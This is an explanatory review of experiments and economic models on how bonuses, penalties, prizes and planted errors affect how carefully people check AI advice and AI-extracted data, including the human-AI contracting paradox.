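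The second measure, 83%, is much higher than the detection rate, 42%. This participant rejected only 5 of the AI's 12 wrong answers, because they had already made the same mistake on 6 of the other 7. A manager who saw the 83% might think the participant was catching most of the AI's errors.

Both measures are also imprecise for any one person. Under each pay scheme, people saw four reviews with right advice and four with wrong advice, and about half of their first answers were wrong. Each measure therefore depended on about two reviews per person per scheme.

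### More time, little more accuracy

With the penalty in force, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Their accuracy hardly changed.

| Scheme | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 52% | 55% |
| Bonus and penalty | 54% | 55% |
| Bonus with a time limit | 51% | 52% |

(Haduong and Smith print these same figures for each of three groups that saw different explanations. That conflicts with the significant difference in accuracy they report between the groups, so the figures may be averages over everyone.)

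The two-point rise in first answers under the penalty could easily be due to chance, and it had disappeared by the final answer. Haduong and Smith conclude at one point that the penalty lowered overall accuracy, but elsewhere they describe performance as largely unaffected, which fits the table better. Their statistical model links pressure to lower accuracy, but it gives one estimate for pressure as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the time limit.

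People had little skill to apply when they made an extra effort, since those working alone judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time. When asked how they had decided, 24 participants mentioned grammar, typos or punctuation, 23 mentioned how specific the review was, and several admitted guessing. If typos are a poor sign of whether a review is fake, spending 40% longer looking for them will not improve accuracy much.

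By contrast, people could solve many more of the reasoning puzzles once they had pay and feedback. *Human-AI Complementarity* contains weak evidence of a similar effect. Its bonus did not raise overall accuracy, but on the questions that the AI got wrong, people working without the AI were right 67.1% of the time if they were offered a bonus and 61.4% if they were not (p = 0.049). These questions were harder, but people still did better on them than guessing. Haduong and Smith accept that pressure might improve performance on tasks where people have more skill, and they recommend testing this.

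The fake-review experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty makes people take longer, but weak evidence about whether penalties work in general. It is most relevant to jobs like the one the researchers had in mind, where crowdworkers label text to train AI models. Many of those labels are matters of judgment, and a penalty could slow the work without improving the labels.

Haduong and Smith also expected people who dislike risk to be more careful. Haduong's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (2025), includes the same experiment and reports that more risk-averse people were less likely to switch to right advice and no better at resisting wrong advice. But one of the two questionnaires behind this result classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, while the other classed 70% as risk-averse. The analysis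 also did not test whether risk-averse people reacted more strongly to the penalty.

### Hurrying with time to spare

The time limit had a larger effect than the penalty. People took about 20 seconds per review with the timer and about 30 without it. The limit was 30 seconds, so Haduong and Smith think people had plenty of time left and rushed because the clock made them anxious.

Feeling hurried probably explains part of the ten-second drop in average time per review, but the averages exaggerate its effect. If someone spends 15 seconds on one review and 45 on another, the average is 30. A 30-second limit would shorten only the second review, but the average would fall to 22.5. Some of the drop must therefore come from slow reviews that people had to cut short. An experiment could measure the effect of feeling hurried alone by showing a timer with a limit so long that nobody needs to hurry.

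One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." On the other reviews, the same person looked for typos and missing punctuation. Another ten participants said they came to rely on the AI because it had agreed with their first few judgments. Without feedback, agreement was their only sign of accuracy, and it was a poor one because people who are right about half the time will often agree with an AI that is also right half the time.

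Everyone worked under all three schemes, so some habits from one may have carried over to the next, as hurried habits did in the experiment with alien patients. That would make the differences between the schemes look smaller than they were.

### Explanations under pressure

Haduong and Smith also varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation. One group of 99 people saw no explanation. Another 102 saw the review with words highlighted according to how strongly the classifier associated them with real or fake reviews. The other 101 read a short argument written by ChatGPT, for example that a review was deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides.

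The researchers got these arguments by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend. It defended wrong answers as readily as right ones, so people couldn't tell whether the AI was right from the fact that an argument existed.

This table compares the penalty and the time limit with the plain bonus.

| Explanation | Penalty: taking right advice | Penalty: resisting wrong advice | Time limit: taking right advice | Time limit: resisting wrong advice |
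|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | little change | down 6% | little change | down |
| Highlighted words | up | no change | down | down |
| Written argument | down 5% | down 8% (significant) | down (significant) | down (significant) |

The three changes marked as significant were all in the group that read written arguments; the other changes could be due to chance. Under the plain bonus, that group had done better than the others on both measures, so it had more room to get worse under the time limit. Even with all three schemes combined, it was slightly more accurate than the other groups, so the results don't justify taking written explanations away from hurried reviewers.

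Under the time limit, people seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, since they resisted wrong advice less often and also took right advice less often. Haduong and Smith attribute the losses to people relying more on the AI. That would explain why people resisted wrong advice less, but people who simply deferred more would also have taken right advice more often. Perhaps people can recognise a bad argument more easily than a fake review, but only if they have time to read the argument carefully.

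Other experiments offer less evidence that written explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest when they saw its prediction with no explanation.

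Task difficulty may matter too. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that explanations based on individual features of a case reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were difficult. Highlighted words are this kind of explanation. Highlighting also seems to have made the AI less convincing in the fake-review experiment. The classifier associated words such as "is" with genuine reviews, which would mean little to a person looking for typos. Under the plain bonus, people who saw the highlighting followed correct advice less often than people who saw no explanation, though an earlier experiment with a similar interface found the opposite.

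### How the paper's conclusion changed

The title of Haduong and Smith's first version stated that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. The revised title refers only to how pressure influences it. In the revised version, the original headline finding became a hypothesis that a threatened loss would lead people to use advice more appropriately, and the researchers rejected it.

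The change reflects new data as well as more cautious wording. The revised results must come from an experiment the researchers ran after releasing the first version, because ChatGPT wrote its explanations on 20 January 2025 and they ran all three explanation groups at the same time. The researchers failed to reproduce the conclusion in their 2024 title, which weakens it as evidence for raising the stakes.

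### Penalties when people can decline to answer

Participants in the fake-review experiment had to answer even when they had no idea, so the penalty could only make them try harder. Many reviewers can instead pass a doubtful case to a colleague. A penalty then has a second use, because it gives people a reason to pass on cases they would probably get wrong. If declining costs nothing, a person who wants to earn the most should answer only when their chance of being right is above

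penalty / (reward + penalty)

With Haduong and Smith's amounts, that threshold is 61.5%. With no penalty it is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people could earn or lose 10 cents on each film question, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than 50% chance of being right. The researchers reminded some of them of the money before every question. When these people could not consult the AI, the money raised the share of questions they declined from 32% to 41%. When they could consult it, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. They answered about 16% of questions correctly and lost roughly 6 cents per question, so they would have done better to decline them all.

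People presumably kept answering because the AI had made them confident. If so, a penalty will not lead reviewers to skip the cases the AI gets wrong unless they can also tell when it might be wrong. The experiment introduced the reward and the penalty together, so it cannot show how much the penalty contributed.

Bonuses can direct effort to particular questions. In one version of the scheme tested in *When Thinking Pays Off*, only some questions carried a bonus, and people relied less on the AI for those questions specifically.

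### A larger experiment on the size of the penalty

A newer experiment, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026), varies the penalty but keeps the reward fixed. The researchers registered a plan in August to test 400 people from Prolific. Participants count objects in images under a time limit. They earn $0.25 for each correct count and face a randomly assigned penalty of $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for each wrong one. Data collection was due to end on 7 October 2026, and the registration lists no results.

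Counting is a better task for testing the effect of pay than judging fake reviews, because anyone can count more accurately by taking more care. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so a person who always copied it would earn about 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per image, depending on the penalty.

Each person completes one set of 30 images with the AI available and another without it, then bids for access to the AI in a third set. Chupak and colleagues expect higher bids from people who face larger penalties. Some of that increase would occur simply because avoiding an error saves more money when the penalty is larger. If the AI raises someone's accuracy by 5 points, it is worth about $0.56 over 30 images at the lowest penalty and $0.94 at the highest. The researchers also ask people how accurate they think they are with and without the AI, so they can check whether the bids exceed what people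 expect to gain.

The software records when participants reveal the AI's count and when they click to copy it, so the data could show whether a larger penalty makes people copy fewer wrong counts, fewer right ones, or both. One of the first two recommendations is correct and the other is off by one, in random order, which could show whether an early mistake makes people more careful later. Despite the experiment's title, everyone faces the same time limit, so the results will not show the effect of the time limit.

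## A bonus for the best checkers of AI-extracted data

An employer who doesn't want to pay for every right answer can instead offer a prize to the most accurate workers. This fixes the cost in advance, but most workers get no prize, however carefully they check. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested such a prize on 2,784 Americans from Prolific. Most were experienced online workers. Among those who had also answered an earlier survey, the median person had completed 523 tasks on the site.

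### Checking one figure

Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Companies sort their emissions into Scope 1 (their own operations), Scope 2 (the electricity they buy) and Scope 3 (everything else, such as business travel). A set of course slides, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, includes an example with these figures:

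| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scope 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scope 3 | 860 | 533 |

In this example, the AI gives the 2020 Scope 3 emissions as 523. The reviewer has to mark that value as correct or incorrect, and it is incorrect because one digit is wrong. The AI could also have taken a value from the wrong cell, such as 860 (the wrong year) or 0 (the wrong scope). Or it could have accurately copied a number that broke one of the rules printed at the bottom of every screen. For example, a value had to cover the whole company and could not be a percentage.

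The researchers wrote the "AI" values themselves and based the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. The "AI" value was wrong for four of those seven, so someone who accepted every value would score 43% and someone who rejected every value would score 57%. Participants averaged about 67%.

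The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. The first three values were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI lasted. Some people had to type the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong, while others only had to flag it. Half the participants learned just before they started that the most accurate tenth would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone got.

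### Less than a penny a table

An average worker had a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence for the whole task, or 0.75 pence per table. Workers spent about 55 seconds on each table, so the bonus added roughly 50 pence an hour to their expected pay.

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, missed errors or false flags. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the final version of the paper, which *Harvard Data Science Review* published in April.

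The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect. Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the full estimates from an earlier version of the analysis. The table below converts them into approximate percentage points, assuming that people missed about a third of the errors and rejected about a third of the correct values.

| | Accuracy | False flags | Missed errors |
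|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus offered | +0.4 | +2.1 | −2.6 |
| First three values wrong | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Typing required | +1.1 | −5.3 (significant) | +2.4 |

Each row compares people who had only that feature with people who had none of the three. The 95% range for the bonus runs from a loss of about 2 points of accuracy to a gain of about 3.

Among people who also had to type corrections, the bonus seemed to reduce flagging. Beck found this hard to interpret. It may be a fluke, because the model included 16 effects of combining features, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

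The early errors made no difference either, as people who started with three wrong values later reviewed much like those who started with three right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have held firm beliefs about AI from the start, or may have judged each table on its own. The procedure they describe includes no feedback during the task, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

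### The cost of flagging an error

The typing requirement made rejecting a value more work than accepting it. Survey researchers know that people who learn that a "yes" leads to extra questions start to answer "no". Beck and colleagues expected reviewers to avoid extra work in the same way, and those who had to type did flag fewer values.

The 2025 preprint is inconsistent about how this affected accuracy. In one passage, accuracy was significantly higher when people had to type (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). In another, accuracy was unchanged, based on a regression that adjusts for people's age, sex, ethnicity, speed and attitudes to AI. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions no gain in accuracy, only that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values.

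The dissertation's estimates help to reconcile these statements. False flags fell by about 5 points, a well-supported result. Missed errors rose by about 2 points, but that rise is not statistically significant in the dissertation's model. With three right values and four wrong ones, the two changes nearly cancel out. Accuracy rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance, so typing probably left accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

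The extra work is a disincentive to catching errors. For someone who values their time at £9 an hour, five seconds of typing is worth 1.25 pence, more than the average worker could expect to earn from the bonus per table. Everyone who caught an error had to do the extra work, but only one in ten of those offered the bonus received it.

Typing may also have made some people check more carefully. Someone who wrongly suspects an error has to look for the right value, and may then find that it matches the AI's. That would reduce false flags without letting more errors through, and could explain why false flags changed more than missed errors did.

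An employer could easily mistake this effect for an improvement. If only 10% of the AI's values were wrong and a typing requirement changed behaviour by the same amounts, people would catch fewer errors, but overall accuracy would rise by about 4.5 points because they would also reject fewer of the many right values.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of workers judge the values and another correct the ones they flag, so that flagging doesn't create extra work for the first group. They also ask whether loan officers become less willing to reject an AI's recommendation when they have to document their reasons.

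### Why the prize made no difference

Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small, or that people may not have expected to win it. They also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was too hard for extra effort to help.

The researchers have some evidence that participants tried hard. Participants often took longer than expected, and some sent messages saying they found the work motivating. Accuracy also varied widely between tables, which would not happen if most people were clicking without reading.

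But the typing result suggests that people could have caught more errors, since some apparently let a value pass to avoid typing a number. In the dissertation's model, the slower three-quarters of participants were also about 6 points more accurate than the fastest quarter, and the share of errors they missed was 12 to 15 points lower. Among these slower participants, taking more time brought little benefit. People chose their own pace, so the fastest workers may have differed in other ways, but some of them could probably have done better by slowing down.

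The detection rates for different kinds of error show where extra effort might have helped:

| What was wrong with the AI's value | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| An altered digit | 82% |
| A value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A value that broke the rules | 31% |

Anyone can catch an altered digit by comparing two numbers, so inattention probably explains most of the 18% that people missed. A bonus could plausibly reduce those misses, but it would help less with the third kind of error, where people had to understand the rules as well as read them.

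Participants did even worse on a table from BlackBerry's report. The AI's value was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. To judge it, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the average emissions of the local power grid or the electricity contracts they have signed.

If the BlackBerry table and the rule-breaking value were both among the seven that counted, nearly two-thirds of all mistakes were on those two. They would also have kept many careful workers from winning the prize. Someone who got only those two wrong would have scored five out of seven. If each answer was independent, roughly a fifth of participants would have scored six or seven, so five would not have been enough to reach the top tenth.

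Even people with a realistic chance of winning had little reason to check longer. Suppose one more right answer would raise someone's chance of the prize from 10% to 30%, making that answer worth 15 pence. If a second look makes a right answer 5 percentage points more likely, the look is worth 0.75 pence, which is what that person earns in three seconds at £9 an hour. A second look is worth nothing to people who are sure to win or sure to lose.

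The small prize and the hard tables therefore explain the result better than the idea that everyone was already doing their best. One way to check this would be to compare how many altered digits people caught with and without the bonus. If the rates were the same, the prize was probably too small to motivate anyone. If the bonus helped with altered digits but not with the rules, the main obstacle was skill.

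### A $250 prize for judging headlines

A prize that sounds much larger can also fail. *Fighting Misinformation with Artificial Intelligence* (Nagelhout, 2025) describes an experiment in which Max Lu, Bertrand Schneider and colleagues at Harvard and other universities asked 300 people to judge whether news headlines were accurate. Some received $1 for taking part, while others had a chance to win $250. Some could also open an AI's analysis of how credible each headline was.

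People offered only the prize spotted false headlines about as well as the comparison group but were worse at recognising accurate ones, so they did worse overall. The AI analysis alone brought no noticeable improvement. People who had both the prize and the analysis did better than those who had neither.

Lu and Schneider conclude that motivation and information work best together. One possible reason is that the prize led more people to use the AI. A quarter of those who had the tool never opened it, and people gave nearly half their answers without consulting it. Comparing how often people opened the tool with and without the prize would test this explanation.

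The experiment is less informative about catching an AI's errors, because participants judged headlines and the AI was an optional adviser. The $250 may also have been worth less than it sounds. If 150 people had competed for a single prize, for example, each person's chance would have been worth about $1.67.

Paying for each headline has worked better. The University of Cambridge describes four experiments with more than 3,300 Americans, split equally between Democrats and Republicans. Half were offered up to $1 for judging headlines correctly, which made them 31% better at telling true from false. They did best at identifying accurate news that favoured the other party. Presumably many could already recognise such news and only needed a reason to call it true.

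Paying people for each correct answer also improved accuracy on the film questions in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, and pay combined with feedback improved accuracy on the reasoning puzzles. These schemes differed from the £0.75 prize in several ways, including the task and the amount, so the comparison can't show that paying per answer made the difference.

### How other experiments pay people

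Researchers pay participants in so many ways that it is hard to compare their results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Bonuses appear in 52 of them. Only 12 discuss how pay might have affected the results, and only five discuss how the researchers explained the pay to participants. Eight don't mention pay. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

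The schemes in the review also give different people a reason to check carefully:

| Bonus | Who gains from checking more carefully |
|---|---|
| $0.05 for each correct label | Everyone, on every item |
| $5 for accuracy above 65% | Mainly people close to 65% |
| $1 if one randomly chosen answer is right | Everyone, but only slightly on each item |
| Extra pay for the two people who earned the most virtual money | Only people who might come first or second |

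Participants' beliefs about the pay also matter. In another study in the review, researchers promised $2 to at least the most thorough half of participants, then secretly paid everyone. People may try harder for a prize that half of them will win than for one that only a tenth will win, even if the average payment is the same.

Kaur and colleagues advise researchers to first decide which behaviour they want to encourage, and employers face the same decision. The £0.75 bonus rewarded overall accuracy, so keeping a right value counted as much as catching a wrong one. A company harmed more by missed errors than by false flags would need to reward detection more heavily.

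### Reviewers who like AI

Missed errors were more closely linked to participants' attitudes to AI than to the bonus. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about AI and automation. In the dissertation's model, those with more favourable views missed about 7 percentage points more of the errors than the sceptics. They also rejected about 3 percentage points fewer of the correct values, but their overall accuracy was still about 3 points lower.

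The dissertation's estimates don't support Beck and colleagues' claim that these attitudes are the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The gap in missed errors between the fastest quarter and everyone else was about twice as large as the gap linked to attitudes, and some differences between demographic groups were larger too. The link also doesn't prove that liking AI causes people to miss errors, since sceptics may differ in other ways that the model did not include.

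The 1,554 people who joined without taking the survey performed much like those with favourable views. Beck and colleagues consider the people who joined this way typical of the workers an employer would find online, so an ordinary group of reviewers may miss more errors than sceptics would.

However, the sceptics' higher accuracy depended on how often the AI was wrong. They flagged more values, both correct and wrong, which helped because four of the seven values that counted were errors. If the same differences held at other error rates, sceptics would still catch more errors, but they would be more accurate overall only where more than about a quarter of the AI's values were wrong.

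## Why paying for accuracy gets expensive as AI errors become rare

A prize worth less than a penny per table did little to make people check emissions figures more carefully, even though more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. Most AI systems at work are wrong far less often, so each check is less likely to earn the reviewer anything. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described how this makes it more expensive for employers to pay someone to check an AI as it becomes more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

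### How large the bonus has to be

A simple version of the argument uses four quantities. Checking one output takes time and effort worth *c* to the reviewer. The AI is wrong with probability *e*, and a check catches a wrong output with probability *d*. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer checked, but pays an accuracy bonus *b* whenever the final output is correct.

A reviewer who accepts everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the AI is right, which comes to *b*(1 − *e*) on average. A reviewer who checks also earns it on the errors they catch, so they get *b*(1 − *e* + *ed*) − *c*. (This assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct output.) The check therefore adds *b* × *e* × *d* to the reviewer's pay, and is worth making only if that covers its cost:

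*b* ≥ *c* / (*e* × *d*)

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $0.50 and catches 80% of errors.

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus per correct output | Average pay per output | Part earned by catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.25 | $6.13 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $62.50 | $62.38 | $0.50 |
| 0.1% | $625.00 | $624.88 | $0.50 |

The reviewer always earns $0.50 per output by catching errors, which equals the cost of checking. The rest of the pay is for answers the AI got right on its own, and the reviewer would receive it without checking. This share is 92% of total pay when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and over 99% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

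This expense can make an employer give up on reviews that would be worth having. With 1% errors, checking prevents 0.8 errors per 100 outputs, so each check is worth its $0.50 cost if an error does more than $62.50 of damage. But the employer has to pay $62.38 per check, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least about $7,800 of damage. If the damage is between $62.50 and about $7,800, the employer saves money by having no reviewer.

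Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, lists three ways a rational employer might respond to the paradox: limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The last option can be rational under the same numbers, even though it sounds perverse. Suppose each error costs $10,000.

| | Pay for reviewing | Damage from remaining errors | Total per output |
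|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong 2% of the time, with a reviewer | $31.13 | $40.00 | $71.13 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time, with a reviewer | $62.38 | $20.00 | $82.38 |
| AI wrong 1% of the time, no reviewer | $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The employer does best with the AI that makes twice as many errors, because a smaller bonus is enough to get its output checked.

### Spot checks, fines and long batches

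Employers rarely know whether every output was correct, so they might verify a random 5% and pay the bonus only on those. This reduces verification costs without making the incentive cheaper. At a 1% error rate, the bonus for each verified output would have to be $1,250, and average pay would still be $62.38 per output.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general result for any payment that depends only on which final outputs are correct, including payments based on random spot checks or comparisons with other reviewers' answers. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, it has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. For more complex payment schedules, the minimum they derived grows with the logarithm of 1/*e*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the first minimum rises tenfold and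 the second only doubles, but both keep rising without limit as errors become rarer.

The result depends on pay never being negative. Otherwise, the employer could pay a flat 62.5 cents per output and deduct $62.50 for each error that got through. On average, a reviewer who checked everything would lose 12.5 cents per output and keep 50 cents, enough to cover the effort, while one who never checked would lose all their pay. But each missed error would cost the reviewer their pay for 100 outputs, and even a careful reviewer would miss one error in every 500 outputs.

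The proof also requires a single payment schedule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could instead judge a long batch as a whole, for example by paying $310 if no errors are left in 300 outputs. With 1% errors, a reviewer who checks all 300 has a 55% chance of being paid, for an average payment of $170, and puts in $150 worth of effort. One who checks nothing has a 5% chance, for an average of $15. Checking everything is the better choice, and it costs the employer only about 57 cents per output. However, 45% of careful reviewers would earn nothing for the batch, and the employer would have to find out whether each of the 300 outputs was correct.

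### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution. The employer deliberately puts errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of these. Reviewers can't tell which outputs have planted errors, so they have to check all of them to earn the bonuses.

Let *s* be the share of items with a planted error. A check now earns *s* × *d* × *b* on average, so the bonus has to be at least

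*b* = *c* / (*s* × *d*)

If the employer plants errors in 5% of items, the bonus is $0.50 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $12.50. A reviewer who checks 100 items catches four of the five planted errors and earns $50, which equals the cost of the 100 checks. The employer pays about $0.50 per item whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%, because reviewers no longer earn anything for the AI's own correct answers. In practice, the bonus would have to be slightly higher to make checking worthwhile, and the employer would also pay for creating the planted items and for the time spent on them.

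The full model lets reviewers choose how hard to check. More effort catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort costs more and achieves less. Reviewers increase their effort *x* until a little more would cost as much as it earned:

*s* × *u*(*b*) × *q*′(*x*) = *c*′(*x*)

Here *u*(*b*) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, *q*′(*x*) is how quickly the chance of catching an error rises with effort, and *c*′(*x*) is how quickly the cost of that effort rises. The AI's error rate does not appear in the equation. In the paper's simplest example, the detection rate equals *s* × *b*. If checking perfectly costs $0.50 of effort, a $16 bonus on 5% of items would lead reviewers to catch 80% of errors, at an average cost of 64 cents per item.

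Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers know the bonus and how often errors are planted, respond rationally, and are all alike. The researchers tested the scheme on survey and protein data, using simulated reviewers who behaved as the model assumes. It matched the statistical precision of three standard methods for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. On the survey data, it still did better than those methods when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected. The savings depend on real reviewers responding to the scheme, which these simulations did not test.

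*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study in which bonuses tied to items with known answers made online workers more accurate, although those workers were not reviewing an AI's output.

### Why false flags have to cost something

Real reviewers sometimes reject correct outputs, which Yin and colleagues' model rules out. A bonus for catching planted errors gives reviewers a reason to do this more often. If the job is only to accept or reject, someone who rejects all 100 items without reading them gets credit for all five planted errors and earns $62.50. A careful reviewer earns $50 for $50 worth of work.

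The employer therefore has to charge reviewers for false flags. If careful reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs, a bonus of $13.33 for each planted error caught and a charge of 70 cents for each false flag would be just enough. This table ignores the AI's own rare errors.

| Per 100 items | Planted errors caught | False flags | Pay | Cost of effort | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
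| Checks everything | 4 | 4.75 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Rejects everything | 5 | 95 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The three strategies tie, so a slightly higher bonus and charge would make checking the best one. The employer can collect the charge because it comes out of bonuses the reviewer has already earned. To know when to charge it, the employer needs to include some items with known answers on which the AI is right, or have someone recheck everything reviewers reject.

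These two amounts also determine how suspicious reviewers should be. With a $13.33 reward and a 70-cent charge, reviewers earn more by rejecting any output that seems more than 5% likely to be wrong. An employer who finds false flags costly would want a higher charge. The typing requirement in the emissions experiment worked a little like such a charge, but reviewers also had to do the extra typing when they were right to reject a value.

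### When reviewers recognise the planted errors

The scheme fails if reviewers can spot every planted error at a glance, because they then have no reason to check anything else. If they can spot only some, the scheme costs more. Suppose reviewers immediately recognise half of the planted errors in the 5% example. Only about 2.6% of the remaining items have a planted error, so the bonus has to rise from $12.50 to about $24.40 to keep people checking. Reviewers also collect this larger bonus on the obvious items for no effort. Average pay rises from $0.50 to about $1.10 per item, still far below $62.38.

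Yin and colleagues suggest planting real errors that the AI made earlier and people corrected. These resemble the AI's other errors, but the employer needs a stock of them. Altering correct output is easier in bulk, but the alterations may look different from the AI's usual mistakes. The researchers think this difference matters less when finding an error takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading, because a reviewer would still have to read the text to find the planted error.

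Airports face the same problem with the fake weapons they insert into X-ray images to test screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that if a large batch contains only a few items with known answers, workers can work together to identify them and check only those carefully. An employer would need to keep replacing these items, especially if reviewers learn the answers afterwards as part of their training.

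### Small differences in skill, large differences in behaviour

So far the reviewer has only had to decide whether to check, but in many jobs people can also do the task without the AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much of the work to hand to the AI and how carefully to check it. The worker's payoff rises with success and falls with failure and effort. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand.

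It is always best for a worker to do every task by hand, hand every task to the AI without checking, or hand over every task and check the results. A mixture is never better, because each task handed over brings the same gain or loss, so if handing over one is worthwhile, handing over all of them is too. The best choice can therefore differ for all the tasks of two workers who are almost alike.

In the paper's main numerical example, workers succeed 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. At full effort, one fairly fast worker could catch 41.2% of the AI's errors and another could catch 41.9%. The example's numbers imply that the first does every task by hand. The second gives every task to the AI, checks its work with about three quarters of full effort, and catches 35% of the errors. The second worker saves effort but succeeds slightly less often, 74.3% of the time.

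A better AI can also make the results worse. When the AI is right 65% of the time, an equally fast worker who is very poor at checking does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, this worker hands everything over without checking, and the success rate falls to 70%. The worker gains because they value the time saved more than the lost accuracy, but the employer bears most of the loss from the extra failures.

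The sudden jumps depend partly on the model's assumptions about cost. When Huang and colleagues made delegation increasingly costly as workers delegated more, some workers handed over only part of their work and the change became gradual. In another version, a time limit left some workers too little time to do the work manually or check it thoroughly, which pushed them towards delegating more or checking less.

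The researchers also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, while the AI alone got 14 right. Working with the AI took about a third less time. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But that estimate depends on the one-case difference between 15 and 14, so it illustrates how to use the model and does not test it.

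### Paying for the effort itself

Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers for checking that the employer can observe, such as opening the source document. In their model, this leads more workers to check, and fewer get worse results with AI. It also avoids the contracting paradox, because the reward does not depend on finding an error. However, workers can look busy without checking.

*When Thinking Pays Off* tested a payment of this kind on 180 people who classified distorted photographs within a five-minute limit. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the item rather than accept the AI's answer. People offered the bonus chose to solve an item and then submitted the AI's answer 38% of the time, compared with 17% of the time in the group without the bonus, and some admitted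 doing this for the money.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gaming, though, because people who solve more items themselves will agree with the AI more often even if they are honest. If both figures are shares of all items, about 44% of the answers people chose to work out themselves matched the AI's in the bonus group, compared with 35% in the other group.

The bonus did not improve accuracy, which was 63.2% with it and 64.3% without it. A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only for solving items where the AI was unsure of its answer. This group was right 65.3% of the time, and the gain came from the items that carried the bonus. This fits the checking inequality, since a check is worth more where the AI is more likely to be wrong. However, people in this group finished fewer items in the five minutes and reported more mental effort.

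### How fact-checkers behaved

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured how people's effort changes with the AI's confidence. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people from Prolific each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, and they could look things up. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often the statements were actually true, so about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true. People earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the more accurate they were, the better their chance of winning $20. They learned the right answer after each statement.

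As the theory predicts, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50-50. But checking a statement rated certainly true should earn almost nothing, so someone who cared only about the money would have cut their time by much more.

People also worked hard for little money where the AI was unsure. On the 50-50 statements, they were right 62% of the time, 12 points above what copying the AI would have scored. At 35 cents per correct answer, those 12 points were worth about 4 cents per statement, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. The average statement took 47 seconds. People may have enjoyed the task, wanted to be right, or overestimated how much their checking helped.

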